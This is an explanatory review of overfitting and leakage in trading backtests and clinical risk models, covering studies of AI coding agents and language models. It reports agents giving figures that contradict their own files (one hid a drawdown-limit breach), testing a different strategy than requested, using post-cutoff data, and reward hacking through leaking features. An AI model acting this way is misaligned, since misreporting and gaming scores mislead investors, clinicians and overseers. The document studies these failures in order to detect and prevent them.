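Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built the correction into a significance test. An ordinary test compares the measured Sharpe ratio with zero, while theirs compares it with SR0, the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

```text
SR0 = √V × [(1 − γ) Z(1 − 1/N) + γ Z(1 − 1/(Ne))]

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR0) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )
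```

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of returns, V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The last square root corrects for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. This correction matters for strategies that make small gains most days and occasionally lose a lot, because their Sharpe ratios are less reliable than they look.

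An annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed daily returns is 3.4 standard errors above zero, which looks very convincing on its own. If the strategy was the best of 10 independent trials whose Sharpe ratios varied only as much as luck would make them, its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.96. For the best of 100 it is 0.79, and for the best of 1,000 it is 0.54. An investor who requires 0.95 would accept the strategy only in the 10-trial case, although its returns are identical in all three.

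Short tests raise the threshold further. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials when it evaluated its planned strategies on 139 days of data. That put SR0 at 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, and none of the strategies came near it. The paper had to estimate V from theory because most of the logged trials had measured something other than a Sharpe ratio.

The full calculation requires each portfolio's returns as well as its final score. *VST* (2026) describes a system of agents that selected the best 20 of 852 portfolios. The researchers computed the threshold for 852 trials, and 47 portfolios cleared it. But they had saved only the portfolios' Sharpe ratios, so they could not correct for skewness and kurtosis. They also note that the portfolios were correlated, which makes a threshold for 852 independent trials too strict.

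### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* proposes a different check, which tests whether picking the best strategy in one part of the data helps in the rest. The procedure starts with a table of daily profits, with one column for each strategy the researcher tried. It cuts the rows into 16 consecutive blocks and goes through all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. For each choice, it finds the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in those eight blocks and ranks that strategy against the others in the remaining eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which the selected strategy ranks below the median in the remaining blocks.

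If the strategies are pure noise, the winner should rank below the median about half the time. In one example from Bailey and colleagues, it did so in 74 percent of cases. The winners' Sharpe ratios were all positive in the blocks used to choose them, but about 78 percent were negative in the other blocks. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if the probability that the winner ranks below the median exceeds 5 percent.

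Both checks look for results that fail to repeat in new data, as lucky ones tend to, so they miss leakage, which does repeat. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, demonstrated this by planting a strategy that could see future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both tests easily. A ratio that high would look suspicious, but a strategy with a smaller leak would also keep its high rank if the leak worked equally well in all 16 blocks.

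### What an agent does to the number of trials

Both methods require information about every strategy the researcher tried. An agent that writes a backtest, reads the Sharpe ratio, changes the rule and runs it again is running a new trial each time. If it saves only the final script, a reviewer sees one strategy and one backtest, so even a perfect review of that code would not reveal the earlier trials. In the example above, leaving 100 independent trials unrecorded would make a deflated ratio of 0.79 look like near certainty.

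Gençay's system avoids this by sending every candidate through a single evaluation function, which records it. It used two language models and searched up to a hundred candidates at a time. None of the strategies it discovered held up after the correction for the number of trials and a test on later data, while simply holding the market did. A strategy with a small but real advantage would probably have failed too, because Gençay calculates that confirming even a moderate advantage can take decades of data.

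A follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), required the agent to clear the rising threshold during the search. The agent reported finding nothing certifiable in 36 of the 37 searches with this rule, and reported a strategy in all 16 searches without it. Performance on later data was indistinguishable from zero in both groups, so the rule changed what the agent reported rather than what it found. Using the raw number of trials can make the threshold much too high, because a hundred trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. The formula gives about 1.4 standard errors for seven trials, compared with 2.5 for a hundred.

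Recording every trial can also make the threshold, SR0, too low. SR0 is the product of √V, the standard deviation of the trials' scores, and a factor that grows with the number of trials. An agent that adds mediocre strategies reduces the variation in scores. After 100 trials, adding one with an average score lowers √V by about 0.5 percent and raises the other factor by only about 0.1 percent, so the threshold falls. Gençay calls this variance dilution and proposes either setting a minimum for the variance in advance or never letting the threshold fall.

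### A model that remembers the test period

When a language model makes the trading decisions, future information can enter a backtest even if the code and data contain no errors. A model that finished training in 2025 has probably learned how well-known stocks moved in 2020, and it may use that knowledge when it trades in a backtest of that year. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that this knowledge is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and is "invisible to data-pipeline audits".

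Wang tested the memory of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, by asking how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had the right direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

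The amount this memory adds to returns is harder to estimate. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) had three ordinary language models trade five technology stocks in 2021, before their cutoffs, and again in late 2024. Their returns relative to holding the stocks fell by 15 to 22 percentage points between the two periods. Commercial models designed to contain no information from after January 2020 showed no such fall. But the relative return of a random trading strategy also fell by 10 points, so the market may account for part of the decline.

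Testing only after the training cutoff removes the problem, but for a recent model this leaves just a few months of data. Wang also runs each period with company names and dates hidden, which makes recall harder. Li and colleagues give the model two prompts, one containing the financial data and one written to draw out its memory, and subtract the influence of the second from the first. In the three larger models they tested, the subtraction left returns after the cutoff nearly unchanged, as expected.

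Hiding company names during the backtest does not help if the model has already used its memory to design the strategy. An agent asked in 2026 to write a trading rule and test it on 2020 to 2024 might favour chip makers because it has read that they did well. The finished script may use only lagged prices and never call a language model. Bailey and colleagues raised the same objection about experienced human researchers, but a language model may remember far more companies.

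### An audit of 91 papers

Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, counted how often papers on trading with language models guard against these problems. The audit covers 91 papers from a curated collection of 233. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions, the analysis script and five hypotheses before coding any paper. Language models then answered the questions and had to support each answer with a quotation, which a script looked up in the paper. A second coder, blind to the first one's answers, recoded 18 papers and agreed on 89 to 100 percent of them, depending on the question. Sixteen of the 91 papers contained no trading test, which left 75:

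| What the paper does | Papers | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts no trading costs | 38 | 51% |
| Deducts costs at a flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| Models costs from data | 7 | 9% |
| Controls for the model's memory of the test period | 21 | 28% |
| Reports a number of trials or adjusts for it | 30 | 40% |
| Deducts costs, controls for memory and reports trials | 5 | 7% |

Trading costs are a separate problem from leakage and selection, but they can also erase a profit. A strategy that pays 10 basis points a day in costs loses about 25 percent a year to them.

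Of the 51 papers whose test period is not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, the audit found that 50, or 98 percent, did not control for memory. This percentage is high largely because the group excludes papers that clearly test after the cutoff, which is the most common control. The share of all papers with some control, 28 percent, is more informative.

The figure for reporting trials is too high. Of the 23 papers that gave a count without adjusting for it, 13 had counted repeated runs of the same strategy with different random seeds. These runs are useful, since Wang found that two runs differing only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, but they don't show how many strategies the researchers tried. Without those 13 papers, the number that disclosed their search or adjusted for it falls to 17, or 23 percent. Zhang had predicted fewer than 10 percent and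 reports that the hypothesis failed.

The collection is not a random sample, and Zhang sells research tools in this field, although the answers and quotations are public. A separate survey, *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. Of the 80 trading systems it examined, 47 reported transaction costs, 50 split their data consistently in time, and 48 dealt with survivorship bias. Only 47 specified how their simulated orders were executed, so readers may be unable to tell whether the other 33 traded at the same price that produced the signal.

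The median test period in Zhang's audit was 12 months. Thirteen papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. The best of 25 independent, worthless strategies would be expected to reach that figure over 12 months. Some of these researchers may have chosen their strategy before looking at the test period, in which case the comparison doesn't apply to them. Most of the papers in the audit don't report how many strategies were tried, so readers cannot correct for this selection.

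## Coding agents that build their own backtests

An investor can now describe a trading strategy to a coding agent and leave it to find the data, write the backtest and report the result. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a simulated investor to test how well this works in *FINCOSMOS*. The investor approved the work 35 times in 150 sessions, and programs found a disqualifying fault in all 35 cases.

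### How the test works

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, plays the investor. The investor's strategy has six components: which stocks to select, when to be in the market, how to weight the portfolio, how to limit risk, how to execute trades, and what costs to assume. The model first describes the strategy vaguely and gives details only when the agent asks. The ten tasks all use U.S. stocks, with portfolios ranging from a small basket to the whole market.

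The agent receives no dataset. It can search the web, run code and query a financial data service. Each task has a cutoff date, but Cao and colleagues do not hide later data, so the agent has to exclude that data itself. A session has up to six turns of 300 seconds each.

Four agents took part: Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Kimi Code running Kimi K3. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 also answered the same requests without tools. Each of the five setups attempted every task three times.

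A session counts as accepted only if the investor is satisfied and the work passes 15 veto checks. Programs alone decide five of these. Three of the five, in simplified form, are:

```python
data.date.max() <= cutoff                       # no data from after the cutoff
(trades.fill_date > trades.signal_date).all()   # every trade comes after its signal
abs(rebuilt_return - reported_return) <= 0.02   # the trades reproduce the reported return
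```

For the last of these, a program rebuilds the returns from the agent's trade log and prices. The session fails if the log or the prices are missing, but a mismatch only lowers its score. The other two program checks test whether the work is complete. Six more vetoes use programs and a language model to compare each component of the strategy with the investor's request. Claude Opus 5.5 alone decides the remaining four, which include whether the conclusions are supported and whether every trading rule has a single executable definition.

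Because the date checks compare only dates, a backtest could pass them and still have survivorship bias or use revised company accounts filed under their original publication date.

### The 35 sessions that satisfied the investor

Nobody can rebuild the returns reported in 29 of the 35 sessions, because the agent left out the trade log, the prices or both. Fifteen sessions failed at least one of the two date checks. In 15 sessions, including some of those that failed a date check, the agent tested a strategy other than the investor's or left a rule too vague to execute. Only two sessions had none of these faults, and their reported returns did not match the ones the program rebuilt.

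In many sessions, the agent also reported figures that didn't match its own files. Anyone with an equity curve, which records the portfolio's value over time, can recalculate the main performance figures. The reported figures matched the curve in 10 of the 35 sessions and differed from it in 11. In 12 others, the agent reported figures without delivering a curve.

One of these sessions came from Kimi Code. The investor had asked for short-term reversal, which means buying stocks that have recently fallen in the hope that they recover. Kimi Code ranked stocks by their 21-day momentum, which favours recent winners. The two rules can differ by a single minus sign:

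```python
past = close / close.shift(21) - 1    # return over the past 21 days
momentum = past.rank(axis=1)          # highest ranks go to recent winners
reversal = (-past).rank(axis=1)       # highest ranks go to recent losers
```

Kimi Code's report gave a maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, of 18.96 percent and stated that its figures came from the delivered equity curve. The maximum drawdown on that curve is 21.91 percent, which can be computed with one line of code, `(equity / equity.cummax() - 1).min()`. The investor had asked for a stop at 20 percent, so the error hid a breach of that limit.

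### What a failed date check means

The table shows how many of each agent's 30 sessions passed the main steps.

| Agent | Investor's strategy | Data within cutoff | Trades after signals | Returns reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| Codex | 9 | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi Code | 4 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without tools | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

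Across the four agents, 55 of 120 sessions passed the cutoff check and 63 passed the check that trades follow their signals. A failed check does not always mean look-ahead bias, because a session also scores zero and fails if the agent delivers nothing that a program can check. The model without tools, which could not run a backtest, failed both date checks in all 30 sessions. A single price from the day after the cutoff is also enough to fail the cutoff check, even if the strategy never traded on it.

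The programs therefore confirmed that the data stayed within the cutoff in 46 percent of agent sessions, and that trades followed their signals in 53 percent. The remaining sessions either had proven violations or lacked evidence, and Cao and colleagues do not report how many fall into each group. They describe the 15 signed-off sessions as having used data from after the cutoff or filled trades before the signal, but these sessions were also counted by failed checks, and some may have failed because there was nothing to check.

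Claude Code's results suggest that some violations were real. It passed the trade-date check in 21 sessions but the cutoff check in only 11, so in at least ten sessions its trades had usable dates but failed the cutoff check. Late data probably explain some of those failures.

A backtest supplied to the agent can also contain errors. In *AutoScientist-Quant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found two leaks in evaluation code they had reused from earlier trading agents. The code used the whole sample, including the test period, to compute some of the scores that guided the search. A filter also failed, so the code scored models on their training data. Every system that reuses such code inherits its leaks, much as later papers on civil war inherited the imputed training file.

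### What each judge would have let through

If the investor's opinion had been the only test, 35 sessions would have counted as successes. Adding the four vetoes that a language model decides alone would have left 17:

| Agent | Investor satisfied | Also passed the language model's vetoes | Passed all 15 vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Kimi Code | 6 | 2 | 0 |
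| Gemini CLI | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 17 | 0 |

The choice of judge also changes the ranking. Gemini CLI ties for first place in the investor's opinion but comes last of the four agents after the language model applies its vetoes.

The language model's grades closely matched those of two financial experts, who graded 30 sessions on the same four vetoes. Cao and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.87 between the model and the experts and 0.93 between the two experts. But none of the four vetoes involves recalculating a return, so an expert who applied only those criteria would have passed much the same reports. In 10 of the 17 sessions, the only vetoes that failed were the recomputation of returns and the two completeness checks, which work from the delivered files.

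A judge that reads the code can miss errors too. In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) gave models a full description of each trading strategy, then ran the resulting program and a correct one on the same price data. Claude Opus 5.5's code ran on all 200 tasks it attempted, but in 55 of them its position differed from the correct program's in more than a tenth of the time steps when either was trading. A language model that read the instructions and the code approved all 55.

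The errors Wang and colleagues found in the models' programs included a stop-loss, an order to sell after a given fall, that was tied to the wrong price. With a limit of 5 percent, it might look like this:

```python
stop = 0.95 * close[t]        # wrong: the stop follows the price down
stop = 0.95 * close[entry]    # right: 5 percent below the purchase price
```

With the first version, a stock could lose 30 percent in small steps without triggering a sale. Both lines look like a stop-loss, so a reader who checks only that the program has one may approve either. The judge rejected all seven programs that Wang and colleagues had paired with instructions for a different strategy, so it could detect a mismatched strategy even though it missed errors in how the right one was implemented. The judge was an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer one might do better.

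### Why satisfaction is a poor test of correctness

The simulated investor saw only part of what the agents delivered. At each turn it read up to 20 files, with at most 8,000 characters from each and 12,000 in total, which is too little for a long trade log. Before signing off, it had to cite evidence that it had received a backtest report on its strategy, but did not have to recalculate anything. Cao and colleagues also barred it from using terms such as "point-in-time" and "cutoff", to keep the evaluation's vocabulary out of the conversation. A professional investor might well have asked about look-ahead bias, so the results are more relevant to clients who rely on the report.

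The investor preferred the better sessions, but even those failed. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, calculated before the vetoes, the sessions the investor signed off on averaged 50.8, and the agents' other sessions averaged 21.0.

Satisfaction was even less informative in a study of customer service. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers, without telling them whether the agent had completed the task. The raters were satisfied with 40 conversations, but the agent had failed in 23 of them (57.5 percent). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3 percent, so the raters' satisfaction did not predict success.

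A language model that saw only the conversation and rated how it felt did little better than chance. A language model did better when it could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions and was told to judge whether the task was resolved. On a larger set of conversations, 20.0 percent of those it approved had failed, compared with 40.2 percent overall. Both the instructions and the evidence differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

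People may even rate an assistant lower for being accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave participants one of several versions of the same model. A version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9 percent on a test in which a simulated user kept challenging its answers, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version. Participants found the more accurate version less satisfying. They were discussing policy questions and revising emails, so the study can't show how investors would react to an agent that reports a disappointing backtest.

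A simulated investor may also be easier to please than a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing users on the same tasks. The models were more cooperative, objected less when something went wrong, and often gave more favourable ratings. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The count of 35 sign-offs is therefore specific to this simulated investor, and real clients might have given fewer.

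### How much the zero depends on the rules

Cao and colleagues accepted none of the 120 agent sessions, partly because their rules were strict. All 120 failed one of the two completeness checks, and 119 failed the other. Without these checks, they would have accepted two sessions, both by Codex, but those were the two whose reported returns did not match the rebuilt ones.

Dropping the recomputation check as well would raise the number to about ten. In those sessions, the investor was satisfied, the agent delivered the right strategy, and both date checks passed. Eight of them lacked a trade log or prices, so their returns may be right or wrong. The zero for this group is due more to missing evidence than to proven errors.

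Time probably contributed, since the agents hit the 300-second limit in 70 percent of their turns, which may explain some of the missing files. In ordinary use, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, but The Decoder reported that the longest one in a thousand took more than 45 minutes, longer than an entire session in this test. Agents with more time might have delivered more complete work, but extra time alone would not stop them from using late data.

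Ten tasks is also a small sample. An agent with a true acceptance rate of 10 percent would fail 30 independent sessions in a row about 4 percent of the time, and three attempts at the same task are not fully independent. All the strategies traded only U.S. stocks, without short selling. The simulated investor, the judge and one of the agents used models from the same company.

The two experts reviewed 60 of the failed sessions to check whether the benchmark was at fault. They traced the first decisive error to the agent in 53 sessions, to the simulated investor in 3 and to the grading in 4. Both experts were paid members of the team, but neither had helped build the benchmark. Their findings suggest that a perfect benchmark might have accepted a few of the sessions, but that most of the failures were real.

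### Learning to pass

Cao and colleagues then gave Claude Code a memory that lasted from one session to the next. After each session, a review step used the scores to edit the memory. To protect the hidden strategy, most data and strategy checks returned scores without reasons. The agent practised each task until its first acceptance, and it eventually passed all ten. It needed a median of 34.5 sessions per task (range 12 to 132) and 506 sessions in total.

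Passing once is weak evidence of learning. Ten of the 506 sessions ended in acceptance, a rate of 2 percent, and an agent with a constant 2 percent chance of passing would also need a median of about 35 sessions. The decline in failed vetoes is better evidence. For the median task, the agent failed 6.3 vetoes per session in its first five attempts and 2.6 in the last five before acceptance. The three shortest runs, of 12, 14 and 17 sessions, showed no decline, so luck may have played a larger part in them. Because practice stopped at the first acceptance, the experiment doesn't show how reliably the agent could pass again.

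Some of what it learned would be easy to request at the start, such as a trade log with fill prices and a table specifying all six components of the strategy. Vague trading rules were harder to eliminate and were the last fault to disappear in six of the ten tasks. The investor was satisfied in a median of 34 percent of the practice sessions, long before the work passed the checks.

Even an accepted session could contain false data. The program rebuilds returns from trades and prices that the agent supplied, so invented prices would pass if the arithmetic were consistent. A language model grades whether the data can be traced to a source, but a low grade reduces the score without triggering a veto. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their programs cannot prove every figure is real.

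## Clinical risk models built by agents

Hospitals need to predict which patients are likely to die while they can still help them, but the records used to build a prediction model also describe what happened later. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents leave out this later information when they choose a model's features. In September 2026, the researchers ran DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6-astra ten times each under each of two sets of instructions. Both models used later information in all ten runs when the instructions asked only for the best score, and in none when the instructions also told them to predict at admission.

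### What a hospital knows at admission

Every task in LeakBench is to predict whether a patient will die during the current hospital stay. The finished record of a stay has columns that staff filled in on the first day, such as the diagnoses present on admission, next to columns that they could fill in only later:

| Column | When the hospital has it | How it can give away a death |
|---|---|---|
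| Length of stay | At discharge or death | Death ends the stay |
| Procedures | During the stay | They can include attempts to save a dying patient |
| Complications | During the stay | Organ failure may come a few days before death |
| Last laboratory values | Near the end of the stay | They may come from the patient's final hours |

The column format doesn't distinguish the two groups. Length of stay and age are both numbers, in days and years respectively, and neither column has a date attached.

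Whether a column is legitimate also depends on the prediction time. In two of the benchmark's three datasets, the model predicts at admission. In the third, it predicts 24 hours later, so it may use the earliest laboratory values from 6 hours before admission to 24 hours after it. A blood test taken 20 hours into the stay is a legitimate predictor there, but would be a leak in a model that predicts at admission.

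Kapoor and Narayanan would classify these columns as illegitimate features. As with the columns that revealed civil wars, a separate test set does not help, because it contains them too. Shuffling the labels would expose the leak in the noise example, but it would not expose this one. Shuffled labels have no relation to the length of stay, so the score drops to chance, as it would in a sound analysis.

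### Three sets of records

Bao and colleagues simulated the first dataset, which imitates the front page of a Chinese inpatient record. About 8 percent of the simulated patients die. Three of the seven columns leak the outcome: length of stay, procedures, and complications that were not present on admission. The researchers generated these columns from the outcome and set the strength of the leaks to match a study of real patients, so they know exactly which columns leak and by how much.

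MIMIC-IV is a research database of real records from a single medical centre. The benchmark uses 430,731 adult admissions, of which 2.0 percent ended in death. The database does not mark which diagnoses were present on admission, so Bao and colleagues classified its columns by timing. They count length of stay, procedures and laboratory values from the whole stay as leaks.

The third dataset covers 1.94 million admissions to 14 Chinese hospitals. The researchers excluded two hospitals with implausibly low recorded mortality, which left 1.79 million admissions to 12 hospitals, with a death rate of 0.52 percent. These records do mark which diagnoses were present on admission, so the researchers can separate existing illnesses from later complications.

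To protect patients, the researchers sent no real records to outside companies. They used DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models only on the synthetic data, and for the real records they tested small language models that run on a local computer.

### Runs with and without a time rule

Each agent could examine the data with Python for a few steps. It then submitted its decisions, including the features, model type and evaluation method. A program compared the features with the prediction time and refitted the same model without any that leaked.

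The basic prompt told the agent to maximise AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) and did not specify a prediction time. The prompt for a second set of runs added that the model must predict at admission and use no later information. In August 2026, Bao and colleagues also tried warning the agent that a program would check for leakage, and then letting the agent revise its work after feedback from that program. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking feature.

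| Model | No time rule | Time rule | Time rule and warning | Feedback from the checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6-astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | not run |

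Ten runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. A model that leaks in all 10 runs may have a true rate as low as 69 percent, and one that leaks in none may have a rate as high as 31 percent. The difference between the two prompts is much more certain, because both September models worked on the same ten datasets with and without the rule, which changed the outcome every time.

The rule did not name any column, so the September models had to infer that a patient's length of stay is unknown at admission. They did so in every run. They could probably have made the same inference when the prompt left out the rule, but their choice of features did not reflect it.

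The August results show that stating the rule is not always enough. DeepSeek V3 broke it in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four. Comparing the August and September results does not establish that newer models follow instructions better, because access to the models and the testing program also changed. The August transcripts are unavailable, so nobody can check what those agents did.

The September DeepSeek result comes from a second attempt. In an earlier batch, the agent had five steps instead of eight. Without the rule, seven of its ten runs ended with no readable answer and the other three leaked. With the rule, none of the eight readable runs leaked. Bao and colleagues then raised the step limit to eight and made the new batch their main one. Choosing the main batch after seeing an earlier one is a weakness, though the two batches agree.

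The researchers tested Claude Fable 5.1 by hand in chat sessions, using a folder that contained only the data and the task. The model confirmed that the late columns raised AUROC, then excluded them because they would be unknown at admission. Its three clean runs are weak evidence of how often it leaks, since an agent that leaks half the time would produce three clean runs in a row one time in eight. They also don't show that Claude has improved, because the earlier Claude model that leaked in all four of its runs had a different version of the task. They do show that an agent asked for the highest AUROC won't necessarily leak.

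### The same leak without a language model

Bao and colleagues also gave the task to forward selection, a routine much older than language models. It starts with no features and keeps adding the one that most improves the validation score:

```python
chosen, best = [], 0.5
while len(chosen) < len(columns):
    trial = {c: validation_auroc(chosen + [c])
             for c in columns if c not in chosen}
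    c = max(trial, key=trial.get)      # the column that helps most
    if trial[c] <= best:
        break                          # nothing helps any more
    chosen.append(c)
    best = trial[c]
```

In all ten runs on the synthetic data, the routine selected all three leaking columns, adding the first after fewer than three steps on average. It also chose late columns on both sets of real records.

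This code has no bug, and it involves no misread prompt, intent to cheat or understanding of what the columns mean. A table with columns recorded too late to use for prediction and an instruction to maximise a score are therefore enough to produce the leak. Bao and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose, but they do not attribute intent to the agents.

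The result does not prove that language models leak for the same reason. A language model could include length of stay because many mortality models in its training data do, without comparing any scores. The researchers tested four small local language models with a neutral prompt and with one that stressed accuracy, and all eight combinations leaked, so these models apparently didn't need explicit pressure for a high score to leak.

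Agents in other fields also use information they should not. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open research problems from the sciences and found that each used held-out data during development in one to four of its 15 submissions, or 23 of 135 in total. This rate is much lower than in the runs without a time rule, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

In a more extreme case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent was supposed to learn from data how to solve a type of differential equation, but it fitted no model and never read the training data. According to the paper, the agent mistook the metric for the objective, and so accepted any route to the reference solution. That agent disregarded the stated task, whereas an agent that picks length of stay when nobody has mentioned a prediction time breaks no explicit instruction.

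### What AUROC hides

On the synthetic data, a model had an AUPRC of about 0.45 with the leaking columns and 0.27 when refitted without them. AUROC differed by only about 0.06 between leaky and clean models. On MIMIC-IV, the leak added 0.38 to AUPRC and 0.07 to AUROC.

AUROC and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) both measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, and both can be calculated as averages over the patients who died. For each of these patients, AUROC uses the share of all survivors whom the model ranked lower, while AUPRC uses the share of deaths among the patients ranked at least as high. A random ranking gives an AUPRC about equal to the death rate, which is 0.02 in MIMIC-IV.

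Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and consider the death that the model ranks 100th among the 200. A leak might move most of the survivors above that patient further down the list:

| | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors ranked above this patient | 490 | 98 |
| Share of the 9,800 survivors ranked below (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Share of deaths down to this rank (AUPRC) | 100/590 = 0.17 | 100/198 = 0.51 |

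The change in AUROC looks small because AUROC compares the 392 survivors who moved with all 9,800. AUPRC compares them with the few hundred patients at the top of the list, whom a hospital would act on. When deaths are rare, a leak can therefore greatly change which patients are at the top of the list while barely affecting AUROC.

This makes the error harder to notice. In one set of runs, removing the leak lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.78, and 0.86 is a believable score for a good mortality model. When Bao and colleagues changed the forward-selection routine's objective to AUPRC, the routine still chose all three leaking columns in every run.

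The researchers set the size of the gap on the synthetic data, so it is not independent evidence of how much such leaks matter. They based it on their own study of real patients, in which the late columns raised AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. The MIMIC-IV result is better evidence, though it comes from one centre and depends on which late columns the table contains. How much a leak matters also depends on the type of model. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five other kinds of leak on eight datasets and found that duplicated cases did the most damage with random forests, while leaked feature selection did more with logistic regression and nearest-neighbour models.

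When refitted without their leaking columns, the models performed about as well as one the researchers had built by hand. In the multi-hospital data, the refitted model had an AUPRC of 0.126, compared with 0.120 for the handmade one. The fault was in the original performance estimate, which no hospital could match at admission because three of the model's inputs would not exist yet.

A hospital that believed the leaky score would also overestimate the model's usefulness. Net benefit, a common measure of usefulness, is the number of deaths a model flags minus a penalty for false alarms. If doctors act on any risk above 5 percent, 19 false alarms cancel out one correct warning. On MIMIC-IV, the leaky model appeared to offer a net 13.8 correct warnings per 1,000 admissions, compared with 8.5 after refitting.

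LeakBench checks for five problems, including leakage and reporting a single score for many hospitals. In the multi-hospital data, the AUROC was 0.925 for all patients together but 0.866 at one hospital. The other three checks cover whether predicted risks match actual death rates, whether the risk model has net benefit, and whether it refers patients with unfamiliar diagnosis codes to a human. The small local models often passed most of the checks but failed the one for leakage.

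### Why the origin of a column matters more than its name

Bao and colleagues tested an obvious defence, a list of forbidden column names such as `length_of_stay`, by renaming the columns and leaving the values unchanged. One version used meaningless labels like `f_01`. Another gave the leaking columns names that sounded like admission data, so that `length_of_stay` became `severity_index`. The forward-selection routine chose the same columns as before because it uses only the values. The name filter caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names and in none with either set of new names.

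An agent can unintentionally get a leaking variable past a filter that checks column names. Analysts routinely combine several columns into a new feature, and if one of them is length of stay, a name like `composite_risk` doesn't show that. In the earlier Claude runs, the model did something similar when it included a leaking variable in a count.

The benchmark's own check ignores names and uses provenance. It looks up the source columns of each feature and when the hospital has each of them. In simplified form:

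```python
def allowed(feature):
    sources = provenance.get(feature)  # ["age", "length_of_stay"]
    if not sources:
        return False                   # unknown origin counts as a leak
    return all(known_at[s] <= prediction_time for s in sources)
```

An original column's only source is itself. A combined feature becomes available only when its last source does, so a single late column disqualifies it. The check also rejects any feature without a record of its origin, so an agent can't get a leaking feature through by leaving the record blank.

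This check caught the leak under all three naming schemes. It made no mistakes on 90 test submissions, although the same researchers wrote both the check and the submissions. It relies on the sources the agent declares, so an agent that falsely declares that `composite_risk` comes from age alone will pass. When the agent writes code, the benchmark can extract the sources from the code instead. The check does not cover leaks that arise in preprocessing.

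Someone also has to supply the dates in `known_at`. For the real records, Bao and colleagues assigned them based on the meaning and timing of each field. No independent clinicians have validated these dates, though a study with clinicians is under way. Clinicians might dispute some of them. For example, the benchmark treats every procedure as unknown at admission, but a scheduled hip replacement is known before the patient arrives.

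Once the dates exist, the leak is simple to repair. A short program that dropped the flagged columns and refitted the model removed the leak in all ten runs, with an AUPRC of 0.277. Sending the findings back to a language model instead gave an AUPRC of 0.269, so Bao and colleagues concede that the repair did not need a language model on this task.

The feedback experiments show what kind of information an agent needs. Qwen2.5-14B, a small local model, removed every leak in all three runs after the program told it the general principle about prediction time, without naming a column. When it was told only that it had failed, or simply tried again, it fixed none of the three. In two of the runs with the principle, however, the model also dropped some legitimate features. The average AUPRC with the principle was 0.226, compared with 0.261 when the program named the columns.

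Clear column names may help a language model too. Qwen avoided the leaking columns in two of five runs with the original names, but in none of the five usable runs with changed names. Another five runs with changed names crashed, timed out or gave no readable answer, so this is only weak evidence. The effect is plausible, though, because the name `f_03` doesn't indicate that the column records the length of a stay.

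### An agent's error or an incomplete request

One can blame the prompt for the September leaks, because it set the highest AUROC as the goal and the agents achieved it. The late columns also have legitimate uses. A health authority that reviews deaths after the fact can reasonably include procedures in its model, because by then it has the complete record. Bao and colleagues largely agree. They describe the runs without a time rule as a badly specified objective, and consider only the August runs that broke an explicit rule to be close to gaming the task. If they are right, adding one sentence to the prompt would fix the problem.

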